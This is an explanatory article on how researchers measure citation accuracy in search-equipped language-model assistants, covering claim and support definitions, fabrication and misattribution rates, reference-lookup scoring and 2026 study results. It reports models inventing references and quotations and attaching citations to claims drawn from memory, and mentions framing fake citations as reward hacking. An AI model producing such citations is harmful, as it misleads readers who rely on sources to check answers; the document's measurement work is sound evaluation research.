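# Measuring whether language-model answers cite the right sources

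## What is being measured when an assistant cites its sources

A retrieval-style assistant answers questions by combining a search tool with a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. The assistant searches a fixed collection or the open web, writes an answer from the results, and attaches sources to the statements in that answer. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. ChatGPT with web search and Perplexity work this way.

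Assistants cite sources so that readers can check their answers. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers rarely do, so a wrong citation can remain in an answer for a long time and lend it authority. Researchers have therefore built many tests of citation accuracy. These tests concern provenance, meaning where a claim comes from, which covers both the source the answer credits and the source that actually produced the claim. Some writers use the term more broadly. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes provenance tracing as following a claim through its whole chain of citations, back to the original data.

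The field has no agreed vocabulary. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and counted 300 different metrics; only two evaluation frameworks appeared in more than one study. The definitions below are therefore working definitions, and published studies often use these terms differently or have other terms for the same concepts.

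### From question to delivered answer

Take an invented case. A user asks an assistant whether vitamin D supplements prevent broken bones in older adults.

The assistant first turns the question into search queries, and the search tool returns a list of documents. That list may omit the most relevant trial and include a supplement seller's page. Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten search-equipped models from five companies. Of the citations the researchers could evaluate, 29.2% were to blogs and social media, 21.1% to company sites, 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research. They judged that 27.1% of citations were to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Differences between the companies accounted for 96% of the variance in this percentage, which suggests that the search engine is mostly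 responsible and the model that writes the answer much less so.

Documents are usually too long to give the model in full, so the assistant selects passages and sometimes shortens them. Shortening a trial report can remove the sentence that limits its finding to people with a vitamin D deficiency. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores every citation twice to catch this, once against the shortened text the model received and once against the original passages. The paper uses the term "attribution laundering" for cases where a claim passes only against the shortened text. The gap between the two scores depends partly on the method. When there is no record of which passages the shortened text came from, the same program finds the matching originals and grades whether they support the claim, so its mistakes can compound.

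Next the model drafts the answer. It may misreport a passage, combine two trials into one, or add something from its training that none of the passages contains. Having the model read more does not prevent these errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with anywhere from 2 to 150 tool calls (single requests to a search or browsing tool) per question. From the fewest calls to the most, the share of citations whose page supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic throughout. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, which fits the pattern, but the experiment varied only the number of calls and did not test that explanation against others.

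Systems add citations at different stages. Schreieder and colleagues found 126 approaches that rely on outside documents. Of these, 58% retrieve the documents before the model writes, while 18% write first and look for sources afterwards. A system that looks for a source after writing a sentence tends to find one that agrees with it, whatever the sentence was based on.

Attachment can also fail when the earlier steps succeed. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, describes a case in which a model named the right vaccine trial and reported an efficacy of about 91%, which was roughly correct. But the model gave the ID of an eye study in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and that study never mentions a vaccine. In other cases the reference leads nowhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations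 in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, note that an assistant that retrieves from a fixed collection cannot invent a web address, whereas a commercial product may produce addresses from the model's memory without visiting the page.

Some assistants then run a gate, a checking stage that compares claims with their sources and removes or blocks any claim it classifies as unsupported. A gate can let bad citations through or remove good ones.

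Finally, the user receives the answer or a message that the assistant cannot give one. Even a well-chosen page may no longer be online by then. Seo and colleagues found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, pointed to pages that were no longer accessible. One was the Fifth National Climate Assessment, hosted on a US government domain that had gone offline months earlier. An evaluator who only tests whether links open would wrongly count that report as a fabricated source.

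### Claims, citations and support

A *claim* is one checkable statement in an answer, such as "Hip fractures were equally common in both groups." A pleasantry such as "I hope this helps" doesn't count. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) also requires claims to be atomic (one assertion each), faithful to the text they come from, understandable out of context, verifiable, and phrased as statements. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which many later studies build on, scored whole sentences instead, though it acknowledged that one sentence can contain several claims.

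Evaluators must also decide which claims need a source. Liu and colleagues held that every statement about the outside world does, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exempted only such things as the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. If an assistant tends to leave common knowledge uncited, an evaluator who exempts common knowledge will report a higher citation rate for the same answers.

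A *citation* is a marker that ties a claim to a source, such as a footnote number after the sentence on hip fractures that leads to the trial report. Which sentences a citation covers is a matter of convention. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as covering only the sentence it appears in. Onweller and colleagues let a citation at the end of a passage cover all the uncited sentences before it, on the grounds that language models commonly write that way. A four-sentence paragraph with one citation at the end therefore has one cited sentence under Liu's rule and four under Onweller's.

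A source *supports* a claim when a reader who accepts the source would accept the claim because of it. The trial report supports the sentence on hip fractures if it gives similar fracture counts for both groups. Liu and colleagues asked annotators whether an ordinary listener would affirm the statement if it began with "According to cited webpages", and they sorted individual citations into full, partial and no support. They counted a partly supporting citation as correct only when the statement's sources together supported the whole statement and no single source did. Seo and colleagues use a five-level scale and treat the bottom two levels as failures.

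*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies support by how the answer uses the source: it may quote a sentence, compress several, or infer something the source does not state. In the paper's tests, models did well at quotation and badly at inference. Careful readers are also most likely to disagree about whether a source supports a claim when the claim is inferred, so a question set that requires much inference will produce more failures, and probably more disputed ones. The working definitions treat support as yes-or-no, which simplifies the arithmetic but hides these differences.

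A *fabricated source* is a cited work, page or quotation that does not exist, such as a trial report in a journal issue that was never published. The climate assessment on its dead domain is not a fabricated source, because it existed. Seo and colleagues call a claim fabricated when it is absent from a real source, which can mislead readers who compare headline figures. Under the working definitions, this error is a *misattribution*, a citation to a real source that does not support the claim. The vaccine figure cited to the eye study is also a misattribution, which Jeong calls a wrong-paper citation.

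*Abstention* means declining to answer, or to cite, when support is lacking. For example, an assistant abstains if it says it found no trial in people over ninety and gives no figure for them. How often assistants abstain depends as much on the product as on the difficulty of the question. Of the four search engines that Liu and colleagues audited in early 2023, NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of queries and the other three fewer than 0.5% each. NeevaAI displayed its answers inside an ordinary page of search results, so users still had those results when it gave no answer.

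### The five rates

With these terms in place, the measures are simple fractions.

- Citation rate = claims needing a source that carry at least one citation, right or wrong ÷ all claims needing a source
- False attribution rate = citations to a source that does not exist or does not support the claim ÷ all citations
- Contested fabrication rate = answers to contested questions that contain an invented source, quotation, position or consensus ÷ all answers to contested questions
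- Raw accuracy = questions that the model answers correctly before the system's checks run ÷ all questions
- Full-pipeline accuracy = questions for which the delivered answer is correct and correctly sourced ÷ all questions

A question is contested if credible sources disagree on it, as judged by a rule the evaluator sets before scoring. An answer that says "Experts agree that vitamin D prevents fractures" when they do not agree has invented a consensus. Each raw accuracy figure should be labelled to show whether the model had its search tool switched on or worked from memory, because studies differ on this.

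Several published measures are close to these but not identical. Liu and colleagues' citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement, is roughly 100% minus the false attribution rate. Their citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, is stricter than a citation rate because a statement with a bad reference does not count toward it. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) uses similar measures, called citation coverage and reflection accuracy.

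### A thousand claims

In an invented example, an assistant's answers contain 1,000 claims that need a source. The assistant cites one source for each of 800 claims. Of those 800 citations, 720 are correct, 60 point to real sources that do not support the claim, and 20 point to sources that do not exist.

| What the evaluator counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 800 claims with a citation | 1,000 claims | 80% (citation rate) |
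| 80 false citations | 800 citations | 10% (false attribution rate) |
| 80 claims with a false citation | 1,000 claims | 8% |
| 720 correctly sourced claims | 1,000 claims | 72% |
| 20 invented sources | 800 citations | 2.5% |
| 20 claims with an invented source | 1,000 claims | 2% |

The assistant's false attribution rate is 10% per citation and 8% per claim. The per-claim rate is lower only because its denominator includes the 200 claims with no source. An assistant could lower it further by citing almost nothing, so a false attribution rate means little without the citation rate. Citation rates do vary widely, from 3.9% to 38.5% on the same set of questions among the three models that Jeong studied most closely.

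Counting by answer changes the result more. If the 1,000 claims come from 100 answers, each with ten claims and eight citations, the share of answers with at least one false citation depends on how the 80 false citations are distributed. The share is 10% if they are all in ten answers, 80% if no answer has more than one, and about 57% if they fall at random, since each answer then has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of having none. The false attribution rate is the same in all three cases, but the difference matters to a user who reads one answer at a time.

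The same thing happens with real data. In the study by Seo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet gave an average of 12.7 citations per response. It misrepresented its source in 13.1% of its citations, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one such failure. If every response had about 13 citations and the failures occurred at random, more than 80% of responses would have contained one. So either the failures cluster in certain responses or the number of citations varies a lot between responses, and probably both are true.

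When the assistant declines some questions, the denominator could also be all the questions asked. If the user had asked 125 questions and the assistant had declined 25, the 57 affected answers would make up 57% of answers and 46% of questions. The choice of denominator can change how models rank. In the comparison by Onweller and colleagues, Pixtral Large scored 51.4% on factual support and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, but GPT-5.4 produced a usable cited report for every query, while Pixtral Large did so for only one in six.

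Some citations also cannot be scored. Seo and colleagues collected about 1.27 million citations but could score only about 761,000, mostly because they could not fetch the other pages. Forums blocked their fetching program more often than other sites. They expect forum pages to be worse sources than average, so they regard their failure rates as lower bounds.

The measured failure rate also depends on whether citations are pooled across models. Jeong reports that a language model judged 15.9% of 4,649 citations to real papers as not supporting their claims. The average of the three models' separate rates is about 30%. GLM-5.1 failed on 56.7% of its citations but contributed only 97 of the 4,649, so it barely affects the pooled rate but raises the average sharply.

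The thousand claims are not enough to calculate the other three rates. The contested fabrication rate requires knowing which answers dealt with contested questions. If 20 of the 100 did, and 4 of those contained an invented source or a made-up consensus, the rate would be 20%, even though only 2.5% of citations are to invented sources. Calculating accuracy requires a record of which answers were right. Citations don't provide that record, since the vaccine figure was about right even though its citation was wrong.

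Measuring full-pipeline accuracy also requires a rule for when an answer with many claims counts as "correctly sourced". If the false citations are scattered at random, about 43 of the 100 answers contain none. But every answer leaves two claims without a source, so none of the 100 would pass a rule that requires a correct source for every claim.

### Errors in the checking

All of these figures are accurate only if the citations have been sorted correctly. A grader, which may be a person or a program, does the sorting in an evaluation, and a gate does it inside the assistant. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) provides an example for illustrating the terms for their mistakes. It tests a program that certifies numbers in papers written by AI research agents when it judges that the numbers trace back to their source. Annotators labelled 158 of 211 such claims traceable and the other 53 not traceable.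 In its strictest setting, the program certified 85 of the 211, of which 78 were traceable.

Sensitivity is the share of bad items that a check marks as bad. The program did not certify 46 of the 53 untraceable claims, so its sensitivity was 87%.

Specificity is the share of good items that a check does not flag. The program certified 78 of the 158 traceable claims, a specificity of 49%.

A false positive is a correct citation or claim that a check marks as bad. The program produced 80 of them.

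The percentages describe this sample only, since part of it deliberately over-represents claims that the program had certified.

### Three views of the example

Evaluators who agree on every count in the table can still disagree about how well the assistant did. Some would look first at the 20 citations to invented sources (2.5% of all citations), because a source that does not exist leaves the reader with nothing to check. They would treat the 60 misattributions as a separate, lesser fault.

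Others consider a citation right when the source supports the claim. By this standard, the 60 and the 20 citations fail in the same way, the false attribution rate is 10%, and the remaining 720 citations are right.

A third group would not yet accept the 720, because they think the cited source must also have produced the answer, and a source can agree with a claim that the model took from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced facts in the retrieved passages with false ones and asked the same questions again. If a model repeated the original fact, they could tell it was answering from memory. In the four largest of the six models they tested, between 89% and 100% of the claims answered from memory still carried a citation. *ProvenAI* (2026) raises the related problem that uncited passages can shape an answer even when every document is authentic and every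 citation refers to a passage the assistant retrieved. On this view, at most 720 of the citations are good, and the example does not give enough information to work out the actual number.

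## The view that invented sources should be counted first

The first argument for counting the 20 invented sources before the 60 misattributions is that an evaluator can find them easily. Publishers register a paper's title, authors, journal and year, usually with a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the paper. An evaluator can look up a reference in these registers without reading the paper or understanding the claim. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that few other kinds of model output have a definite right answer on record. By contrast, careful readers can disagree about whether a source supports a claim.

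An invented source is also never acceptable, whereas a citation to a real source that supports most of a sentence might be defensible. Courts and conferences already treat invented citations as a serious error in themselves. A New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up (Verma, 2026, *Is this Citation on Point?*). ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker in 2026 and rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026, *HALLMARK*).

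Invented sources are also worse for readers than misattributions. A misattribution leads to a real document that the reader can compare with the claim, but a search for an invented source finds nothing, and the reader can't easily tell whether the source is imaginary or just poorly indexed. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 references that their program had flagged in conference papers. They concluded that 739 were invalid.

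Invented references also spread into the literature. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. The rise coincides with the spread of AI writing tools, but language models are not the only cause, since people were citing nonexistent works long before chatbots.

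It is less clear that an invented source harms readers more than a misattribution does. A reader can come to suspect an invented source by searching for its title, but has to read a real source to discover that it doesn't support the claim, so a misattribution may well go unnoticed for longer. Much depends on whether anyone checks the references, and in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not do so thoroughly.

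### Looking up a reference

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) describes a typical check. The program first splits the reference into its title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI. This step can fail because references come in many formats, and a garbled title won't match anything. Zhao and colleagues leave such references unresolved, while Xu and colleagues have a language model try to read them again.

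If the reference has a DOI, the program looks it up in Crossref, a large register of scholarly works. The result is rarely enough to tell whether the reference is real, because many real papers have no DOI and a model can attach a working DOI to a title it has made up. When Kim and colleagues used a DOI lookup alone, it caught only about 22% of the faulty references in their main test set.

So the program also searches by title, in Crossref and in the paper index Semantic Scholar, and collects the closest results. It has to accept approximate matches, because records of the same paper can differ slightly in spelling or hyphenation. Xu and colleagues count the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, convert the count to a similarity score between 0 and 1, and accept any score above 0.9. That allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. Only 0.4% of the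 references they took from real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of those generated by language models.

Next comes a comparison of the other details. The program of Zhao and colleagues gives each candidate a score:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap in authors' surnames, and v is the similarity of the venues. The year term y is 1 for the right year, 0.5 for a year off by one, and 0 otherwise. The program labels a reference "existing" if it scores at least 0.85, "unresolved" between 0.60 and 0.85, and "fabricated" below 0.60 or if the search finds no candidate.

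Suppose an assistant gives the exact title of a real trial but only half its authors, a year one too late, and a journal name that has nothing in common with the right one. The score is 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0 = 0.775, so the reference is unresolved even though the trial exists.

An evaluator would ideally sort references into four groups: real, real with wrong details, fabricated, and unverifiable. The trial above belongs in the second group, but an evaluator using a single score cannot distinguish it from a fabricated reference that happens to resemble a real paper. *CiteAudit* (2026), a set of references for testing citation-checking programs, therefore scores existence and accuracy of details separately.

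The unverifiable group is often the largest. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, 36% to 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 existed and 15 remained uncertain. If the rest split the same way, the fabrication rates would rise from 16–55% to 33–75%.

Evaluators also need a database that covers the subject. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looks up American court cases in CourtListener, a legal database, because academic indexes do not cover them. A case missing from CourtListener counts as unverifiable, since the database might be incomplete. Even so, the lookups agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. Some of the disagreement was about whether real works supported the claims, which a lookup cannot determine. But the lookups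 also could not distinguish sources that do not exist from those the databases do not cover, so Naboulsi gave all the unconfirmed references to a language model with web search. Checking whether a source exists therefore takes quite a lot of judgement unless the search finds it.

### Rates of invention since 2023

Later papers most often start from the figures in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews, on topics from Stonehenge to Brexit, and searched for every reference in library catalogues, databases and publishers' websites. They counted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both its title and its authors. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414.

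Among the real references, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 had substantive errors, mostly in dates, volumes and page numbers. The invented articles looked plausible, and only 2% of them named a journal that does not exist. These results are dated, because the researchers ran both models in April 2023 without web search.

More recent models still invent references when they work from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models from eight developers to supply it without web search. The researchers checked each title against four indexes and reviewed every near-match by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a fabricated reference. The rate for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4%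 for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. The combined rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%.

The question set may have raised these rates. In 50 of the 69 passages, the researchers removed a reference that was already fabricated in the published paper, so real sources for some of the claims may be hard to find. However, any real paper counted as a success, relevant or not.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Which model did better depends on whether the denominator includes refusals. Including them makes sense for a user who would rather have no reference than a false one, but not for a developer who wants to know how reliable the supplied references are.

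*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) describes a test of 120 questions, each in Arabic and English, mostly about which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. Half of the questions are about the European Union's GDPR and half are about Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL). Some are traps with no correct article, such as questions about a deadline that appears only in the PDPL's implementing regulations. The test is designed around refusals, so the prompt always lets the model answer that no such article exists or that it is unsure. A forced choice therefore cannot explain the wrong answers.

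The three models in the test gave the right GDPR article for 94% to 100% of direct questions. They fabricated 60% to 77% of the time on the PDPL, by Alrajeh's count. They correctly gave no article for 89.3% of the GDPR traps but only 50.0% of the PDPL traps. The language of the question made little difference, which suggests that the models had learned much less about the Saudi law. Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses because of usage limits on the free services. The highest fabrication rate, 66.7% on traps about the implementing regulations, is based on only nine responses.

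Many of these errors would count as misattributions under the working definitions. Alrajeh classes an answer as fabricated if it cites an existing but wrong article, and 40% of the wrong citations on answerable PDPL questions were within three articles of the right one. Checking citations against a list of the law's 43 articles would therefore miss many of these errors. It would catch a made-up Article 57 and, if the list recorded amendments, Article 32, which a later decree repealed. Alrajeh recommends checking every cited article against the official text before showing the answer to a user. To catch wrong-article errors, that check would have to compare what the article covers with what the user asked, as well as confirm that the article exists.

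The cutoff for a match can matter as much as the definition. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 of them in three databases. Each reference could score up to 60 points for matching the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and Naser counted any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated. With this cutoff, hallucination rates range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a cutoff of 65, they range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and the rate for all ten models together falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. The ranking also changes, and Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth place to last.

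The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. A language model with web search classified 71 of the 75 references it checked from that band as real. Most of the references counted as hallucinated are therefore likely to be real papers cited with wrong details.

### Real papers with wrong details

A model that finds real papers may still describe them badly. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, so they score about equally when only the paper's existence is checked. But Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%. The usual mistake was to give the right first author and make up the others, which still leads the reader to the paper but credits people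 who had no part in it.

Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often models get the details of a reference wrong. They gave three models with web search the titles of 931 papers, with at least the first author's name, and asked for a BibTeX entry for each, a format researchers use to store references. Each entry has up to nine checkable fields, such as year, volume and DOI. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, left 10.1% empty and fabricated 1.8%, and 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 92.7% for well-known papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that the models relied heavily on memory even though they could search.

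Every paper in the test exists, and the prompt named it, so the models had little opportunity to make up a whole paper. The 1.8% therefore does not mean that web search has almost eliminated invented sources.

Scores for the author field are also hard to compare across studies. Rao and Callison-Burch found the field correct in about 91% of entries, but they compared only the first author's surname, which the prompt had already supplied. When they required all the surnames, accuracy fell to about 80%. Topaz and colleagues gave no names in the prompt, required every listed author to match in order, except in lists shortened with "et al.", and found 51.7% correct. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a test of GPT-4o on psychiatric topics, author lists had the lowest error rate of any field, with errors in 14.9% of real references, while 36.2% of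 the DOIs for journal articles were wrong. The studies differ too much in their prompts and matching rules to show which field is generally the weakest.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The studies disagree even about what a fabricated reference is. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, check only the title and identifier, because a preprint and its published version can have different years and models often abbreviate venues and shorten author lists. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or venue as a minor error, but counts a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated because no such work exists.

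The published rules give six different labels to a hypothetical reference that has the exact title, year and journal of a real paper, a different paper's author list, and no identifier.

| Study | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Valid | Only the title has to match |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | Not hallucinated | A title match is enough |
| Naser | Confirmed | Title and year score exactly 80 |
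| Topaz and colleagues | Partial match | The title is real but has no working identifier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Unresolved | The score is 0.80, below the 0.85 required |
| Walters and Wilder | Fabricated | The authors must match too |
| Naboulsi | Fabricated | The title and authors belong to different works |

The choice also affects how checking programs rank. Kim and colleagues scored several checkers on 14 types of faulty reference, and a different one came first when they changed how they counted real works with wrong details. They ask researchers to agree on a definition, and have released labels for each type so that others can recalculate the scores under any definition.

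The prompt also makes a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues asked for references from a limited range of years, mostly recent ones, the share they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models almost always kept to the requested years, but the program could match fewer of the references. Naboulsi found that whether a prompt asks for citations can also change how often a model invents them. Naser's rate differed by subject, at 26.6% for language processing and AI and 50.1% for structural engineering.

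Researchers treat refusals in incompatible ways. Naboulsi counts a response without citations as free of fabrication, which favours models that often refuse. Topaz and colleagues report refusals as a separate outcome. Alrajeh marks a refusal as correct on a trap question and incorrect on any other.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues use a score that rewards giving more references. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the references that exist, and a quantity score that reaches its maximum at five existing references. A model that gives one real reference has a precision of 1 and a quantity score of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. A model that gives ten references, half of them invented, scores 0.67. This ranking may suit someone who wants a reading list and intends to check it, but anyone who thinks an invented source is never acceptable would rank the first model higher.

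Finally, some of the models could search and others could not. Web search adds the problem of dead links, such as the one to the climate assessment. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the model fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) on orthopaedic guidelines. An earlier study found 7.9% for GPT-4o mini on a similar task, but the paper advises caution in comparing the two because their prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions differed. Comparing 7.13% with the 55.4% reported by Topaz and colleagues requires even more caution. Invention rates are most useful for comparing models within one study, and even then the models' ranking can depend on the cutoff.

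### When the source is real but wrong

The main objection to counting invented sources first is that a real source can still be the wrong one. In the thousand-claim example, a perfect existence check would find 20 false citations and miss the other 60. Verma argues that database lookups already catch most invented court cases, and that the harder problem is real cases cited for claims they do not support.

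Checking titles can also miss invented sources. Verma gives the example of a court filing that cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page, but quoted a sentence about lawyers' duties that does not appear in the opinion. The quotation counts as a fabricated source under the working definitions, but the citation would pass a check against a register of cases.

Supporters of the view can reply that existence is a necessary first test, because a source that does not exist cannot support anything. Lookups are also quick enough to run on every citation, so only sources that exist need the slower work of reading. Removing the 20 invented sources from the example leaves 780 citations, of which 60, or 7.7%, are still false.

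Separate counts also help developers find the cause of an error. Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish details that a model made up from details that belong to another real paper, because the second kind suggests that the model retrieved the wrong record. Developers would fix these two faults in different places, but they couldn't tell them apart from a single false attribution rate.

This reply is a convincing reason to check first whether sources exist and to report that result separately. It does not show that the number of invented sources is the best measure of an assistant. An assistant that can cite only documents from a fixed collection will invent almost no sources, however badly it matches those documents to its claims. Nearly all of its false citations will be misattributions, which an evaluator can find only by comparing the documents with the claims.

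## The view that a citation is right when the source supports the claim

Many evaluators count a citation as right if the cited document supports the claim it accompanies. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objected in 2026 that a benchmark was easy to game because it checked whether replacement references existed but not whether they were relevant to the claims.

The argument for this view starts from the purpose of a citation, which is to let readers check a statement. Liu and colleagues call this verifiability, a term they take from Wikipedia, whose rules require sources to fully support each statement. An evaluator who accepts this purpose only has to determine whether the cited text supports the statement. They don't have to determine whether the statement is true, which is hard for all but the simplest claims, or how the model produced it, which doesn't affect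 how readers check it.

### Attributable to identified sources

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a formal test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A system gives a statement s and P, one or more parts of a collection, such as Wikipedia paragraphs. The statement is attributable to P if a typical listener would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. The definition also fixes a time, because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true only from a certain date.

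Many sentences in an answer make sense only in context. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "He was 25 years old." The evaluator has to expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before testing it. The cited paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. The statement still passes because a reader can calculate his age from the two dates.

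Another example requires more inference from the reader. The source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader needs to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Whether a source supports a claim therefore depends partly on the reader's background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each answer and used the majority judgment.

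The annotators first read the answer without its source and decided whether they could understand it. If they could, they then saw the source and decided whether it supported all the information in the answer. Hiding the source at first kept them from using it to fill gaps in a badly worded answer. In a test on 200 questions asked in conversation, they could understand 43.0% of the answers from one small language model, and they judged 82.6% of those fully supported. Only about 36% of all the answers passed both stages, so the 82.6% figure is misleading on its own.

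Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not assess whether the statement is true or how good the source is. They treat the source as a reference work and suggest that evaluators measure its quality separately.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues applied the AIS test to search engines that write answers with citations, using three measures:

- Citation recall = statements that their citations together fully support ÷ all statements that need a source
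- Citation precision = (F + J) ÷ N
- Citation F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here N is the number of citations and F is the number that fully support their statement. J is the number that support part of a statement when no single citation supports all of it but the citations together do. Precision, recall and the false attribution rate each mean little on their own. For example, an answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

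*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated the measurement of recall and precision in a benchmark called ALCE. ALCE replaces the annotators with a natural language inference model, a program that predicts whether one text implies another. Schreieder and colleagues found that nine studies had reused the benchmark.

Let φ(text, s) be 1 if the program classifies the text as implying sentence s, and 0 otherwise. A sentence s with a set of citations C has a recall of 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1. A citation c is "irrelevant" if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, meaning that c alone does not support s but the other citations do. ALCE counts a citation as right if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant.

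Suppose the assistant from the vitamin D example gives this invented answer, with letters for its sources:

"The trial followed 5,000 older adults for three years (A, B). Vitamin D reduced neither fractures nor falls (A, C, D). Doctors now advise against it (E)."

Source A is the trial report, which gives the trial's size, length and fracture results. B is a press release that gives the size and length. C and D are papers that each report the results on falls. E is a guideline on calcium that doesn't mention vitamin D.

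| Claim and source | What the source supports | Liu and colleagues | ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length, A | All of the sentence | Right | Right |
| Size and length, B | All of the sentence | Right | Right |
| Fractures and falls, A | Fractures only | Right | Right |
| Fractures and falls, C | Falls only | Right | Wrong |
| Fractures and falls, D | Falls only | Right | Wrong |
| Doctors' advice, E | Nothing | Wrong | Wrong |

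Recall is 2/3, or 67%, under both rules, because only the sentence about doctors lacks support. Precision is 5/6, or 83%, under Liu and colleagues' rule, which gives an F1 of 74%. Precision is 3/6, or 50%, under ALCE's rule.

The press release is redundant, but it is acceptable under both rules because it supports the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues did not want to penalise such extra citations, since people often add them to make a claim more credible.

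The two rules give different results for the sentence on fractures and falls, which no source supports alone. ALCE removes one citation at a time and tests whether the rest are enough. Without A, nothing supports the part about fractures, so A is necessary. Without C, source D still supports the part about falls, so C counts as irrelevant, and so does D for the same reason. ALCE never tests removing both, which would leave the part about falls unsupported.

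Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalises some partly supporting citations. They knew of no program that could reliably recognise partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. The effect seems modest in their data. Annotators who accepted partial support gave ChatGPT a precision of 76.6% on one set of questions and 52.4% on another, both about two points above ALCE's scores.

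### Results from 2023

Liu and colleagues ran 1,450 queries on four search engines in early 2023. The queries included Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in a response, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Annotators also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each response was helpful and informative.

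| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

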